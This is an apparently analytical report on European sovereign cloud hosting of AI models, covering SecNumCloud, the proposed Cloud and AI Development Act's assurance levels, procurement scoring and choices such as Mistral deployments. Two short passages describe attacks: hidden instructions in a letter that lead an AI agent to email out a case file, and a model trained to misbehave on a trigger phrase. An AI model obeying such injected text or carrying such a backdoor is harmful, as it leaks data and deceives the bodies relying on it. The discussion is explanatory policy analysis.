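The best-documented plan to run closed frontier models in a European-owned cloud is "OpenAI for Germany", which SAP and OpenAI announced in September 2025. The service would run OpenAI's models on Delos for public bodies from 2026. SAP said it would expand Delos to 4,000 GPUs for AI work. If the service keeps up with OpenAI's releases, a German agency could have a European operator without accepting a weaker model. The companies did not promise in their announcement that new models would reach Delos on their release day.

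AWS has to install each service separately in its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, so a model offered in its ordinary Frankfurt region is not automatically available there. The sovereign cloud's first catalogue on Bedrock, AWS's service for accessing AI models, was far shorter than the one in the ordinary European regions and seems to have centred on Amazon's own Nova models. Nova was well behind Anthropic's Claude in capability, so a customer who moved from ordinary Bedrock to the sovereign version could end up with a much weaker model.

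Customers of Microsoft's Sovereign Public Cloud use the same regions as everyone else, so they give up the least, but they also gain the least independence because Microsoft still owns and runs the service.

The companies do not advertise how far their sovereign catalogues lag, but separate clouds for the US government offer a rough comparison. Microsoft gave ordinary Azure customers access to GPT-4 in March 2023 and installed it inside its government cloud about a year later. Suppliers have had practice since then, and a contract like the one between OpenAI and SAP gives them a reason to move faster. But new frontier models now arrive every few weeks, so even a three-month delay can leave a customer several releases behind.

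Some of this delay comes from hardware and certification rather than ownership. An isolated cloud needs its own GPUs, and a supplier will be slow to buy them for a small number of customers. Certification adds to the delay because the certificate covers a defined list of services, so S3NS must bring a new AI service within the scope of its SecNumCloud qualification before offering it as qualified. Adding a new version of a model to an already qualified service should be easier than adding a new service.

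Whether the developer will share its weights is harder to predict. A thief could strip the safeguards from stolen weights, so a developer has both safety and commercial reasons to limit the number of hosts. A strict security certificate could help by giving the developer better grounds to trust a European host.

Google has shown that it is technically possible to run a closed model in a very isolated environment. Since August 2025 it has offered Gemini on an "air-gapped" version of its cloud, which runs in the customer's own data centre without an internet connection.

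Customers can also avoid the problem by choosing a European developer or an open-weight model. Outscale, the cloud company of Dassault Systèmes, holds SecNumCloud certification and has offered models from Mistral since 2024. On any certified cloud with suitable GPUs, a customer can install a downloaded model without waiting for the provider to add it to its catalogue. How much capability the customer gives up depends on the gap between open and closed models, not on the certificate.

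### What the auditors examine

An auditor can learn a great deal about a cloud without querying the AI models that run on it. The Commission's proposal for the new Act describes the EU's three assurance levels. At "basic", the assessor would at least review the technical documents. At "substantial", the assessor would also verify that the security functions match those documents. At "high", testers would try to defeat the security functions with the elaborate attacks that skilled, well-resourced intruders would use. SecNumCloud also requires auditors to examine shareholders, suppliers and locations.

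These requirements apply to the cloud service that hosts the model. A SecNumCloud service would keep its qualification if a ministry used it to run an open-weight model that someone had trained to stop refusing dangerous requests, or one that regularly invented medication doses, because the service's encryption, staff and shareholders would be the same as before.

Security and model behaviour are also hard to separate in practice. An attacker can hide instructions in a letter that an AI agent will read, telling it to email the case file to an outside address. If the agent has permission to read files and send email, the data may leave even though every access control in the cloud works as intended. An auditor who checks permissions could recommend narrower ones, but would have to test the model to find out how easily an attacker can trick it.

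In 2021 BSI published AIC4, a companion to C5 for AI services in the cloud, with criteria on robustness, data quality, explainability and bias. For an AIC4 report, an auditor examines the provider's processes for testing a model, which goes well beyond C5. But AIC4 predates ChatGPT, and C5 does not require it. It also does not replace a safety evaluation of whether a frontier model can help someone build a weapon or will deceive its users.

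Cloud certificates can contribute to AI safety indirectly, because good access controls make model weights harder to steal and complete logs help investigators after an incident. But a purchasing department would be wrong to treat SecNumCloud or C5 as evidence that anybody has tested the model.

### Sovereign in name only?

European competitors often accuse American companies of "sovereignty-washing". Their argument is strongest against services an American company owns. Amazon owns its German subsidiary even if the managers are German, so the CLOUD Act still applies to the subsidiary's data. Nextcloud, a German maker of collaboration software, and other critics say neither local staff nor encryption changes this.

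AWS replies that it designed its servers to prevent its own employees from reading customers' data, so it would have nothing readable to hand over. It also says that its European Sovereign Cloud can keep running if it is disconnected from the rest of the world, and that the staff there have access to a copy of the source code they would need. Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European services, and to keep a backup of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if necessary.

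These measures would make it harder to request data secretly or cut off service suddenly. The parent company would still have legal power over its subsidiary, and outsiders cannot easily test how local managers would act if an American court ordered the parent to do something that German law forbids. The measures also give weaker assurance for prompts than for encrypted files, because a model has to process prompts in unencrypted form.

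Bleu, S3NS and Delos mostly avoid the objection about ownership, so critics focus on the technology they use. If Washington banned Google from supplying S3NS, the service could keep running for a while, but it would stop receiving security updates. Vincent Strubel, the head of ANSSI, accepted much of this criticism in January 2026 when he defended S3NS's SecNumCloud qualification. He said the qualification protects customers against foreign data requests and a remote shutdown, but cannot guarantee independence from all foreign technology. He added that European clouds also depend on American chips and software.

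Foreign courts can also claim authority over European-owned cloud providers. In September 2025 an Ontario judge ordered the French company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to hand over customer data that it stored outside Canada. OVHcloud challenged the order, and French law forbids it to send such data except through official channels. A European provider with business abroad can face the same conflict of laws as an American provider in Europe, although it could close a small foreign subsidiary more easily than Amazon could leave the United States.

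A ban on updates would probably affect AI models differently from the rest of the cloud. An operator that already held a model's weights could keep running it, and it would work as well as before. But the operator would not get the next model, and within a year its customers could be using one far behind the frontier.

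## The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act and its purchasing rules

The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026. The argument over foreign control has moved to CADA because the EU's cybersecurity certificates will probably not include ownership rules. Under CADA, public bodies could normally buy only cloud services that hold one of four "Union assurance levels". Level 1 is the lowest, and more sensitive work would need a higher level.

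Parliament and the Council still have to approve CADA. In November, members of Parliament presented a report on it. They want CADA to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its tech industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The rules would apply one year after the act enters into force, so even if Parliament and the Council agree quickly in 2027, the rules would not bind buyers before 2028.

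### What each level requires

The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). For level 1, the provider assesses itself. For the other levels, it pays an independent auditor to do the assessment, and an auditor reviews the result every year. A service must also meet the criteria of every level below its own.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
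|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign control of the provider | Allowed | Allowed, with safeguards | Only from countries the Commission has approved | Not allowed |
| Customer data | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | In the EU, unless the buyer asks otherwise | Sensitive data always in the EU |
| Staff | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | In the EU | EU citizens in the EU | EU citizens in the EU |
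| Cybersecurity | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |
| Foreign software | No general limit | Allowed, with code audits and a plan for replacing it | Allowed, with code audits and a plan for replacing it | No foreign control over its development |

Until EUCS exists, national certificates such as SecNumCloud would count for the cybersecurity row.

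Level 1 would exclude very few American services. The provider would need a company in the EU and would have to keep its infrastructure and its customers' data there, but the buyer could waive the location rule. A city library could still ask for a model that Amazon offers only with worldwide routing. Chinese cloud providers would find level 1 much harder to meet. A foreign-controlled provider would have to guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, and China has required such reports since 2021.

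At level 2, an American company could still own the provider, but the provider would have to show that neither the US government nor the parent company can read customer data, interrupt the service or force the provider to apply American sanctions that European law does not accept. The sanctions rule would cover a case like that of Karim Khan, the prosecutor who lost his email.

How many American services would pass depends on how strictly auditors apply the rule on data. The Commission's list of audit evidence includes proof that a foreign-controlled provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a request for customer data. Amazon can make such a request technically hard to fulfil, but the CLOUD Act legally obliges it to comply. Taken literally, the list would exclude every American-owned cloud from level 2.

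The Commission probably does not intend that. It wrote detailed level 2 safeguards for foreign-controlled providers, which would be pointless if none of the large ones could pass, and it calls the list of evidence indicative. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026), a report for the think tank Open Future, concludes that level 2 would leave room for "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the American companies.

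Level 3 rules out foreign control, meaning the power to exercise decisive influence over the provider. SecNumCloud sets fixed limits on foreign shareholdings, but CADA's auditors would have to use their judgement. They would look at every owner with at least 5% of the capital or votes, and at veto rights, loans and long supply contracts. The Commission notes that joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify, which favours S3NS. But it also lists a very long supply contract "coupled with structural links" as a possible form of control, and Google is both a supplier to S3NS and a shareholder in it.

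The Commission could also open level 3 to providers from an approved country. That country would need a data-protection adequacy decision, an open market for European clouds and equal access to its public contracts. Its laws could not give it access to data in conflict with EU rules, force a provider to interrupt its service or apply sanctions that European law does not accept, or impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States would have trouble meeting several of these conditions, because the CLOUD Act, American sanctions law and the June 2026 directive against two of Anthropic's models each appear to conflict with one.

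*Beyond the headlines* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy FleishmanHillard, reports doubts that the big American clouds could pass a level 3 audit. Warso and Irion point out that the Commission could still approve a country after CADA becomes law. They want the Commission to consult the public first and publish its assessment of each condition.

### From a risk assessment to a purchase

Each government would have a year after CADA enters into force to list the public activities that use cloud services and help preserve public order, and to assign each one level 2, 3 or 4. The activities would have to fall within certain fields, such as health, energy, transport, defence, justice and policing. The government would consider how sensitive the data is, and what would happen if a foreign state obtained it or the service stopped. Any activity left off the list would need only level 1.

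Governments would make these assessments themselves, with guidance from the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. They would have to send the results to the Commission, which could set a different level if it considered theirs inappropriate. Unless the Commission stepped in, Ireland could put its hospitals' patient records at level 2 while France put the same kind of records at level 3.

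Warso and Irion estimate that about 70% of public-sector activities fall under level 1, which leaves about 30% for the three higher levels. If an unconfirmed estimate that levels 3 and 4 would cover about 10% of uses is right, level 2 would cover about 20%. All these figures are guesses about assessments that governments have not yet made. They also count activities rather than spending, and a single defence contract can be worth more than those of a hundred libraries.

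A provider would apply for recognition to the authority in the EU country where it has its head office. That authority would have 60 days to assess the application, and the other member states would then have 60 days to object. The Commission would settle any remaining dispute. Microsoft would probably apply in Ireland and Amazon in Luxembourg, so a more sceptical government would have to challenge another country's decision.

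The buyers' duties and the recognition procedure would both start one year after the Act enters into force, which is also the deadline for governments to appoint the authorities. Recognition takes up to four months even if nobody objects, so the public register of recognised services could be almost empty on the first day. Small and medium-sized providers would have a head start because their own declarations for level 1 would count automatically. A public body that has to move an existing service would get up to 12 months, but the proposal gives no such grace period for new purchases.

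Private firms in critical sectors, such as banks and energy companies, could make similar assessments voluntarily. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) notes that the Commission could later make the assessments compulsory in some sectors. It could do so without a new law, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The Commission could also prescribe "risk mitigation measures", but it is unclear whether these could include a duty to buy at a given level. The Commission expects regulated firms to copy public buyers' requirements even if they are not compelled to.

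### Does CADA apply to AI models?

CADA grades cloud computing services. It uses the NIS 2 Directive's definition of these as services that give customers on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources. A model offered through an API fits that definition well, since the customer is using part of someone else's GPUs. According to a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026), CADA covers AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely.

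The wording leaves some room for doubt, because the articles on purchasing mention "AI systems" separately from cloud services. But the separate mention would make sense even under Wilson Sonsini's reading, since an agency can also buy an AI system and install it on its own machines. If that reading is right, OpenAI would count as a cloud provider when it sells a ministry access to its interface, and would need an assurance level itself.

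A ministry that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers is not buying a cloud service, so CADA's levels would not apply. The ministry could use weights from any country without a CADA audit.

It is harder to say whether model weights are "software". CADA takes its definition from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where software is the part of an electronic information system that consists of computer code. Weights are numbers rather than instructions a programmer could read, so they could be classed as data, and CADA's software rules would then apply only to the programs that run the model. But weights determine what the system does, much as code does, and developers release them in numbered versions and correct faults in later ones, as they do with programs.

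At levels 2 and 3, providers have to arrange source-code audits for security-relevant software from foreign manufacturers. If model weights count as software, someone has to decide what such an audit involves, since reading the weights does not tell an auditor how the model will behave. Auditors might ask for the training code, which developers of closed models would be very reluctant to show. Or they might accept behavioural tests, in which case CADA would have unintentionally introduced a kind of model testing.

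At level 4, the question could decide whether a model is allowed. The provider must show that no foreign state or company has effective control over the development of its software. This includes the ability to influence the software's technical direction, security fixes and long-term survival. A separate criterion for open-source software requires only safeguards against remote tampering or disruption.

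A strict auditor would apply both criteria to open-source software, because the Commission says that all criteria are cumulative. A Chinese lab decides what goes into the next version of its model, so the model's weights would fail if they count as software. PyTorch, the framework that most developers use to build models, might also fail because an American foundation manages it.

A more lenient auditor would treat the open-source criterion as a special rule that replaces the general one. Anyone may copy and modify open-source software, so the original author controls the next official version but not the copy that a European host maintains. This reading has some support in the Commission's list of evidence, under which providers are to warn customers if open-source software comes under foreign control. That suggests such software can stay in use. But the same list applies to levels 2, 3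 and 4, so it does not settle the question for level 4.

Even a French model could fail the strict test. CADA exempts hardware, so a level 4 cloud may use American chips. But Nvidia's chips need Nvidia's drivers and software libraries, many of which are proprietary, and Nvidia controls their development. On a literal reading, no cloud that runs models on Nvidia chips could reach level 4. FleishmanHillard reports a related argument that no provider can reach level 4 without full control of the chips. The hardware exemption resolves that problem for the chips, but not for the software they need.

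### Three buyers and three models

Suppose a tourist office, a hospital and a defence ministry each want to use a language model through a cloud. The tourist office would almost certainly need level 1. The hospital would probably need level 2 or 3 for patient records, depending on the country. The defence ministry would probably need level 4 for its most sensitive work, because the Commission's assessment method must explain how governments should use the highest level for the most critical activities, including defence.

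| Buyer and level | American model in an American company's EU region | Mistral model on a European-owned cloud | Chinese open weights on a European-owned cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist office, level 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hospital, level 2 | Unsettled: depends on how auditors treat the CLOUD Act | Yes, if the cloud passes its audit | Probably; auditors might want to examine the weights |
| Hospital, level 3 | No, unless the Commission approves the United States | Yes, if the cloud passes its audit | Probably; auditors might want to examine the weights |
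| Defence ministry, level 4 | No | Unsettled: depends on the chips' software | Unsettled: also depends on whether weights are software and how auditors treat open source |

The American model is ruled out at level 3 because of who owns the cloud it runs on. If the developer let a European-owned host run the model, the hospital might be able to use it at level 3. SAP's plan to offer OpenAI's models on Delos is an example of how this could work. Under CADA, the hospital's choice of model would then depend on commercial negotiations between American developers and European hosts.

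A hospital that needs level 3 could probably use a Chinese model on a French cloud, but not an American one from Microsoft's own data centre in Paris. This follows from what the levels measure. Microsoft could, at least in principle, read the hospital's prompts and withdraw the model, whereas a Chinese lab cannot read prompts that the French host processes or withdraw weights that the host has already downloaded.

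The developer of a downloaded model could still have trained it to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to write insecure code or slant its answers. CADA's criteria on "remote features or mechanisms" might cover such a trigger, since an outsider could send the phrase in a letter or email. But no auditor can reliably find a hidden trigger by examining the weights. CADA does not restrict the origin of models, so a government worried about this would need its own restriction.

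### When no recognised service will do

Public bodies could, exceptionally, buy a service without any level. They would have to justify the decision on one of three grounds:

- no recognised service can meet the need, and no adequate or comparable alternative exists;
- a similar tender within the past year attracted no suitable bids or bidders;
- complying would mean a disproportionate cost.

The first ground could preserve access to frontier models when recognised clouds do not offer them. But CADA does not allow a buyer to create that shortage by drafting the tender too narrowly, and EU purchasing law already makes it hard to ask for a product by name. A hospital could not normally demand GPT-6 Astra, but it could test several models on 500 of its own discharge letters and require the winner to make serious mistakes in fewer than 1% of them. If only a model on an unrecognised cloud passed,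 the hospital would have a good argument for the exception. A losing bidder could still argue that 2% would have been safe enough, so the dispute would be about what the hospital needs.

In principle, this would limit how much CADA harms quality. The bigger a frontier model's advantage on the buyer's own task, the easier the exception is to justify. Where a recognised alternative works nearly as well, the buyer has to take it but loses little. However, buyers would need the skill to run such tests and the willingness to defend the results in court. A small hospital might just buy whatever is on the register.

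The cost exception is even less predictable. *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, an analysis by the law firm Eubelius, notes that the Commission has not defined a disproportionate cost. In another recent bill, the Industrial Accelerator Act, the Commission presumed that an estimated cost difference of more than 25% was disproportionate. Eubelius considers legal challenges likely when a buyer uses the exception and a competitor loses the contract, so a cautious official would want a difference much larger than 25% before relying on it.

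Level 4 could make the exception routine. If no cloud with Nvidia chips can meet level 4, a defence ministry that wants a large model will find nothing suitable on the register. It is unclear whether the ministry would then have to look for a level 3 service first or could buy a service with no level. Negotiators could avoid this by clarifying the software test or by requiring buyers to take the best available level.

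### Points for European added value

A level determines who may bid, but CADA would also affect who wins. In tenders for innovative cloud services and AI systems, buyers would have to give some credit for "Union added value", meaning a bid's contribution to a European cloud and AI industry. They would consider whether the bidder uses software or hardware designed or made in the EU, builds on European research, and makes supply more secure. The credit would have to be "ancillary and not decisive", and the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 out of 120 points.

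Suppose a ministry gives 65 points for technical quality, 40 for price and 15 for European added value. It receives two bids with the right assurance level.

| | Maximum | American model, American cloud | European model, European cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | 65 | 60 | 50 |
| Price | 40 | 34 | 37 |
| European added value | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 97 | 99 |

On quality and price alone, the American bid would win by 94 points to 87. The European bid gains 9 points for added value and wins by 2. If its quality score had been 47 instead of 50, it would have lost by one point. Added value can make up for a European bidder's moderate disadvantage on quality and price, but never for a gap of more than 15 points.

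The added-value points decide the contract in this example, even though CADA forbids them to be decisive. Points that could never change the winner would have no purpose, so the Commission probably means that they must weigh much less than quality and price together. But it puts the 15-point limit only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that explains a law without creating duties, and writes only that buyers "could consider" it. A bidder who narrowly lost would have an obvious ground for a complaint.

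The points are for European origin, while the levels measure foreign control, so the two can give different results. A European provider hosting a Chinese model could earn points for its own software and its contribution to the supply chain, but not for the model. An American company that builds on European research could also earn some points.

Two other rules could influence the choice of model. Governments would aim to award at least 25% of their cloud and AI purchases to innovative small and medium-sized firms. Firms that size can seldom afford to train a frontier model, so they would mostly sell products built on other companies' models. Governments would also have to encourage public bodies to use open-source components, taking security and cost into account. This could favour open-weight models whose licences qualify as open source, including Chinese and American ones.

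CADA is also meant to increase the supply of European models. Projects to develop frontier AI could get priority status if at least three member states take part and pool computing time. The EU would at least match that time, as far as its capacity allows. The Commission could also buy AI systems on behalf of national authorities. As a very large customer, it might be able to persuade an American developer to let a European host run its newest model, which no single hospital could do.

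### Safety testing and monitoring

None of CADA's criteria for the four levels concerns a model's safety evaluation, so a service could pass without anyone testing the model, as with SecNumCloud and C5. An auditor might see the model's system card, where developers usually report such tests, but the European Commission lists these cards only as evidence that a foreign company does not use the customer's data to train its models.

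The Commission's defence, in its explanation of CADA, is that the AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights but does not cover sovereignty, so the two complement each other. This division of work is reasonable, since an expert in shareholdings is unlikely to be good at testing models.

The levels could also make it harder to monitor models for misuse. From level 2, the Commission wants evidence that support, monitoring and incident response take place only in the EU. At level 3, the staff have to be EU citizens, and companies under foreign control generally may not provide the support. An American developer's safety team could not normally review a suspicious conversation from a hospital using a level 3 service. The European host would have to review it, and might not have staff who know how to recognise misuse.

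Auditors would also look for contracts that let the provider use data only to deliver the service, and not to improve models or for "any other secondary purpose". A provider could argue that detecting misuse is part of delivering a service safely, but a privacy-minded auditor could call it a secondary purpose. The proposal does not settle this question, which matters for any developer that wants to learn from attempted misuse.

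Customers' data has less protection against AI training than the strict wording suggests. Warso and Irion observe that the ban covers data "generated" by using the service and does not explicitly extend to everything a customer uploads. It also does not expressly stop a provider from training on customer data inside the EU. They propose banning all AI training on such data unless the public body explicitly agrees.

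Some of CADA's requirements could help safety. A provider that uses foreign software at level 2 or 3 needs a plan for replacing it. If this requirement covers models, a hospital could switch models more quickly when someone finds a dangerous flaw. Public bodies could also add safety criteria to a tender. In the example above, the ministry could reserve 10 of its 65 quality points for independent safety tests, and a well-tested American model could then win.

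### Supporters and critics

The European Parliament's research service reported in a November briefing that several European organisations support the European Commission's proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory and fear for their access to the market.

American suppliers have been the most direct critics. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon and Google, responded with *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) on the day the Commission published its proposal.

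The complaint about discrimination is strongest at levels 3 and 4, where a provider can fail because of its owner's nationality, however secure its service is. The Commission replies that trade rules allow such restrictions where they are necessary to protect public order, and that most public services would not need the highest levels. That argument is plausible for a defence ministry's files but much weaker for the added-value points, which also apply to services such as a tourist office's chatbot. CADA's official aims also include a larger market share for European providers, which opponents would cite against the public-order defence in a trade dispute.

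The complaint about fragmentation is less convincing, because several member states already have or are developing their own sovereignty rules, and a single set of criteria would let a provider qualify once for the whole EU. But governments would still choose different levels for similar activities, which FleishmanHillard describes as "One regulation, 27 appetites". A provider that met the level 3 requirements still wouldn't know how many countries' hospitals would ask for that level.

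Free-market critics can also object that fewer eligible bidders will mean higher prices and worse products. This is likely at level 3, where the large American companies would mostly drop out, but the effect should be small at level 1, where they can stay. CADA's supporters can answer that the public sector already pays for its dependence when suppliers raise prices, and that European clouds need customers before they can compete. Both arguments are sound, and nobody can say which effect will be larger until governments have chosen their levels.

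Others think CADA is too weak. Warso and Irion argue that it would probably preserve the status quo, because most public bodies could keep buying from the same American companies at level 1. They also fear that the levels could limit how much protection public bodies can demand. Under CADA, bodies outside the public-order list "shall use" level 1 services, and it is unclear whether a city could insist on level 3. The Commission describes level 1 as a minimum, which suggests that the city could, but Warso and Irion want the law to allow this explicitly.

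This matters particularly to France. Level 3 would extend the central idea of SecNumCloud to the rest of the EU. But if CADA limited how strict national requirements could be, France might have to accept American-owned clouds for work it now reserves for SecNumCloud-qualified providers.

Eurosmart (2026), the association of digital-security companies, strongly supports CADA's aims but has proposed amendments to protect the integrity of the levels and have them applied more consistently. Its members could earn money from stricter certification, while American cloud companies would lose business from it.

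## What European public bodies and regulated firms have chosen

CADA would not bind buyers before 2028, but some European buyers already make sovereignty a condition of purchase. Their decisions show whether sovereignty policy changes which models people use or only which companies host them.

### The Commission's own cloud tender

In October 2025 the European Commission invited bids to supply cloud services to the EU's institutions and agencies. It compared the bidders using its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025), which has eight weighted objectives.

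| Objective | Weight | Example of what the buyer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 15% | Whether the people with the final say are in the EU |
| Legal | 10% | Exposure to foreign laws such as the CLOUD Act |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who holds the encryption keys; who develops and hosts the AI models |
| Operational | 15% | Whether EU staff can run the service without a foreign supplier |
| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
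| Technology | 15% | Open standards and open-source licences |
| Security | 10% | Whether security teams work under EU jurisdiction |
| Environmental | 5% | Energy use and recycling of hardware |

For each objective, officials give the bidder a Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Level, or SEAL, from 0 to 4. This scale is separate from CADA's four levels. SEAL-0 means complete foreign control under foreign law. At SEAL-1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At SEAL-2, EU law can be enforced, but foreign companies keep indirect control and the service still depends on them in important ways. At SEAL-3, foreign control is marginal. SEAL-4 requires a European supply chain from chips to software.

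A bidder's overall grade is its lowest grade on any objective, according to the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*. Excellent encryption therefore can't make up for a foreign parent company that can shut off the service. The buyer sets a minimum grade and rejects any bid below it.

Bids that pass also get a sovereignty score, which counts towards their mark for quality. For each of the eight objectives, officials divide the bidder's points by the maximum and multiply by the objective's weight, then add up the results. A provider that earned half the points for supply chain and full marks on everything else would score 90%.

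The origin of an AI model has little effect on this score, because it is only one of four factors within an objective worth 10%. It could affect the grade more, because the Commission's guidance associates SEAL-3 with "EU design AI", and a strict buyer could limit a cloud that offers only American models to SEAL-2. But the grade focuses on services the buyer considers critical, and the Commission's minimum list of those (such as computing, storage and networks) does not mention AI models. None of the factors covers a model's capabilities or whether anyone has tested it for dangerous behaviour.

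The European Commission required at least SEAL-2 and chose four winners in April 2026 (*Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement*, 2026). Three reached SEAL-3 with technology they mostly develop themselves: Germany's STACKIT, France's Scaleway, and a group led by Luxembourg's Post Telecom that includes OVHcloud. The fourth, a group led by Belgium's Proximus, reached only SEAL-2. That group includes Mistral, but also S3NS, which runs Google's technology. At SEAL-2, the Commission accepts that a service cut off from its foreign technology supplier would keep running without updates or security patches.

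The contracts total €180 million, according to the European Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026). Even if the institutions spent all of it in one year, that would be about 0.3% of the European cloud market in 2024. The Commission's announcement lists only the winners, so it is unclear whether Amazon or Microsoft bid directly, or whether the minimum grade eliminated a technically better offer.

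The Commission has since acknowledged that SEAL-4 is of little use while Europe depends on foreign chips, and suggests relaxing it for now. The Commission also acknowledged that the assessment relied on bidders' own declarations, which took officials considerable effort to evaluate.

### Seven choices of AI model

A customer with a cloud contract still has to choose which model to run on it. The next table covers seven of the better-documented decisions about models. Four of them are French, so the table is much better evidence about France than about Europe as a whole.

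| Buyer | Model and host | Date | Stated reason | What it replaced | Published test before purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French armed forces | Mistral, on French state systems | Agreement of December 2025 | Technological sovereignty | Not stated | None known |
| French civil service | Mistral Medium 3 or later, on Outscale | Trial from December 2025 to June 2026 | Data protection, sovereignty, less duplication between ministries | Some use of ChatGPT and similar tools | Trial of usefulness, not safety |
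| French customs | Mistral, on Outscale | By 2026 | Security | Not stated | None known |
| Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution | Mistral, on Numspot | By September 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | None known |
| German public bodies | OpenAI's models, on SAP's Delos | Announced September 2025, planned for 2026 | Sovereignty and data protection | Not stated | None known |
| European Commission | GPT@EC, with models from several suppliers | October 2024 | A safer alternative to public chatbots | Public chatbots | None known |
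| BBVA, a Spanish bank | ChatGPT Enterprise, from OpenAI | First licences May 2024; agreement for about 120,000 staff December 2025 | Productivity | Not stated | Staff trial |

When the French armed forces' AI agency, AMIAD, signed a memorandum with Mistral in March 2025, the Ministère des Armées said the aim was to secure the technological leadership and sovereignty of French defence. A three-year agreement followed on 16 December, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* reported that Mistral said its models would run entirely on French systems, not on foreign or commercial clouds. By October 2026 the partnership included drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon, according to Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable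 changement de paradigme »*.

France's digital directorate, DINUM, agreed with the economy ministry in November 2025 to provide civil servants with a trial chatbot that runs on Mistral Medium 3 or a later model. The Ministère de l'économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) specifies dedicated SecNumCloud infrastructure at Outscale. DINUM wanted to learn from the trial what staff needed before the state made purchasing decisions from mid-2026.

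Other French bodies made the same or a similar choice. The Ministère de la Justice (2026) adapted DINUM's assistant for its staff. Customs officers use Mistral on Outscale to search a new, much denser customs code in plain language, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Les douanes lancent un assistant IA avec Mistral et Outscale*.

The Caisse des Dépôts uses Mistral on Numspot, a cloud company that its investment arm, the Banque des Territoires, launched with three partners. According to LeMagIT's *PaaS IA souveraine* (2026), Numspot now wants to sell a similar service, with SecNumCloud qualification, to other public bodies and regulated firms. The Caisse has a commercial reason to choose a host in which it holds a stake, so its choice is weak evidence of what an ordinary bank would do.

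The European Space Agency also signed a letter of intent with Mistral in September 2026, according to *ESA et Mistral unissent leurs forces pour accélérer l’IA en Europe* (Belfiore, 2026). The two plan to explore uses in space engineering and Earth observation and to run them on European infrastructure, but the letter is not evidence of deployment.

No large European public body is known to have chosen a Chinese model as its main assistant, but at least one has used a Chinese model as a smaller component. Albert, an earlier AI platform of the French state, used BGE-M3, an open model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that helps software find relevant documents.

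### What decided the choice

Public bodies often cite confidentiality and sovereignty together, although the two can lead to different purchases. A business version of ChatGPT with European data residency could suit a ministry that only wants to stop staff pasting case files into free chatbots, but it would not protect a ministry from US court orders and sanctions. The French justice ministry cited concerns about both leaks and foreign interference.

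Sovereignty probably determined the choice of model for the civil-service assistant before anyone compared answers. When DINUM invited AI suppliers to come forward, its criteria included the independence of the state's IT systems, hosting on a SecNumCloud service in France or elsewhere in the EU, respect for copyright, and the capacity to serve a very large number of users at once. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have met the hosting requirement with its own service, so a European rule clearly narrowed the choice of host and, as a result, the choice of model.

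The armed forces had stronger security reasons to avoid an outside cloud, but those reasons did not necessarily require a French model, since Google already offered Gemini on machines without an internet connection. The ministry's emphasis on technological sovereignty therefore probably influenced the choice, though nobody outside the ministry knows which suppliers it considered or how their models performed.

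In the German plan, sovereignty seems to have determined only the choice of operator, since Delos would run American models. BBVA seems to have given sovereignty even less weight, since it bought directly from OpenAI. Evidently, a bank under European financial supervision could do this without waiting for a sovereign host.

In these seven cases, sovereignty probably decided the choice of model for the French armed forces and civil service, and perhaps for French customs. It affected the choice of host in Germany and had no visible effect on BBVA's choice. The Commission and the Caisse des Dépôts have published too little about their reasons to tell. No buyer gave language as a reason, though one might prefer Mistral for its French. Price is also hard to rule out, because the economy ministry put at most €129,849 into the trial but no published comparison shows what an American supplier would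 have charged.

A larger collection of software purchases suggests that buyers tend to have several motives. Seven of the 22 announcements Sarkar collected date from 2020 or later, and six of those seven cite digital sovereignty. Three of the six also cite cost. Most involve office software, operating systems or cloud services rather than AI. The announced changes also may not last. Munich, Vienna and parts of Lower Saxony's administration reversed earlier moves to open-source software.

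It is hardest to establish what each buyer would have used without a sovereignty policy. For a French tax official, the alternative to DINUM's assistant could have been ChatGPT, a tool built by the ministry or no AI at all. The policy would have given the official a somewhat worse tool if the alternative was ChatGPT, and a tool sooner if the alternative was no AI. No buyer in the table has published a comparison of its chosen model with the best American model on the buyer's own tasks.

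### What European organisations use overall

Outside these cases, European organisations still spend most of their software money on American products. David Amiel, France's minister for public accounts, told a parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that American companies receive 80% of what European firms and administrations spend on cloud services and software (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026).

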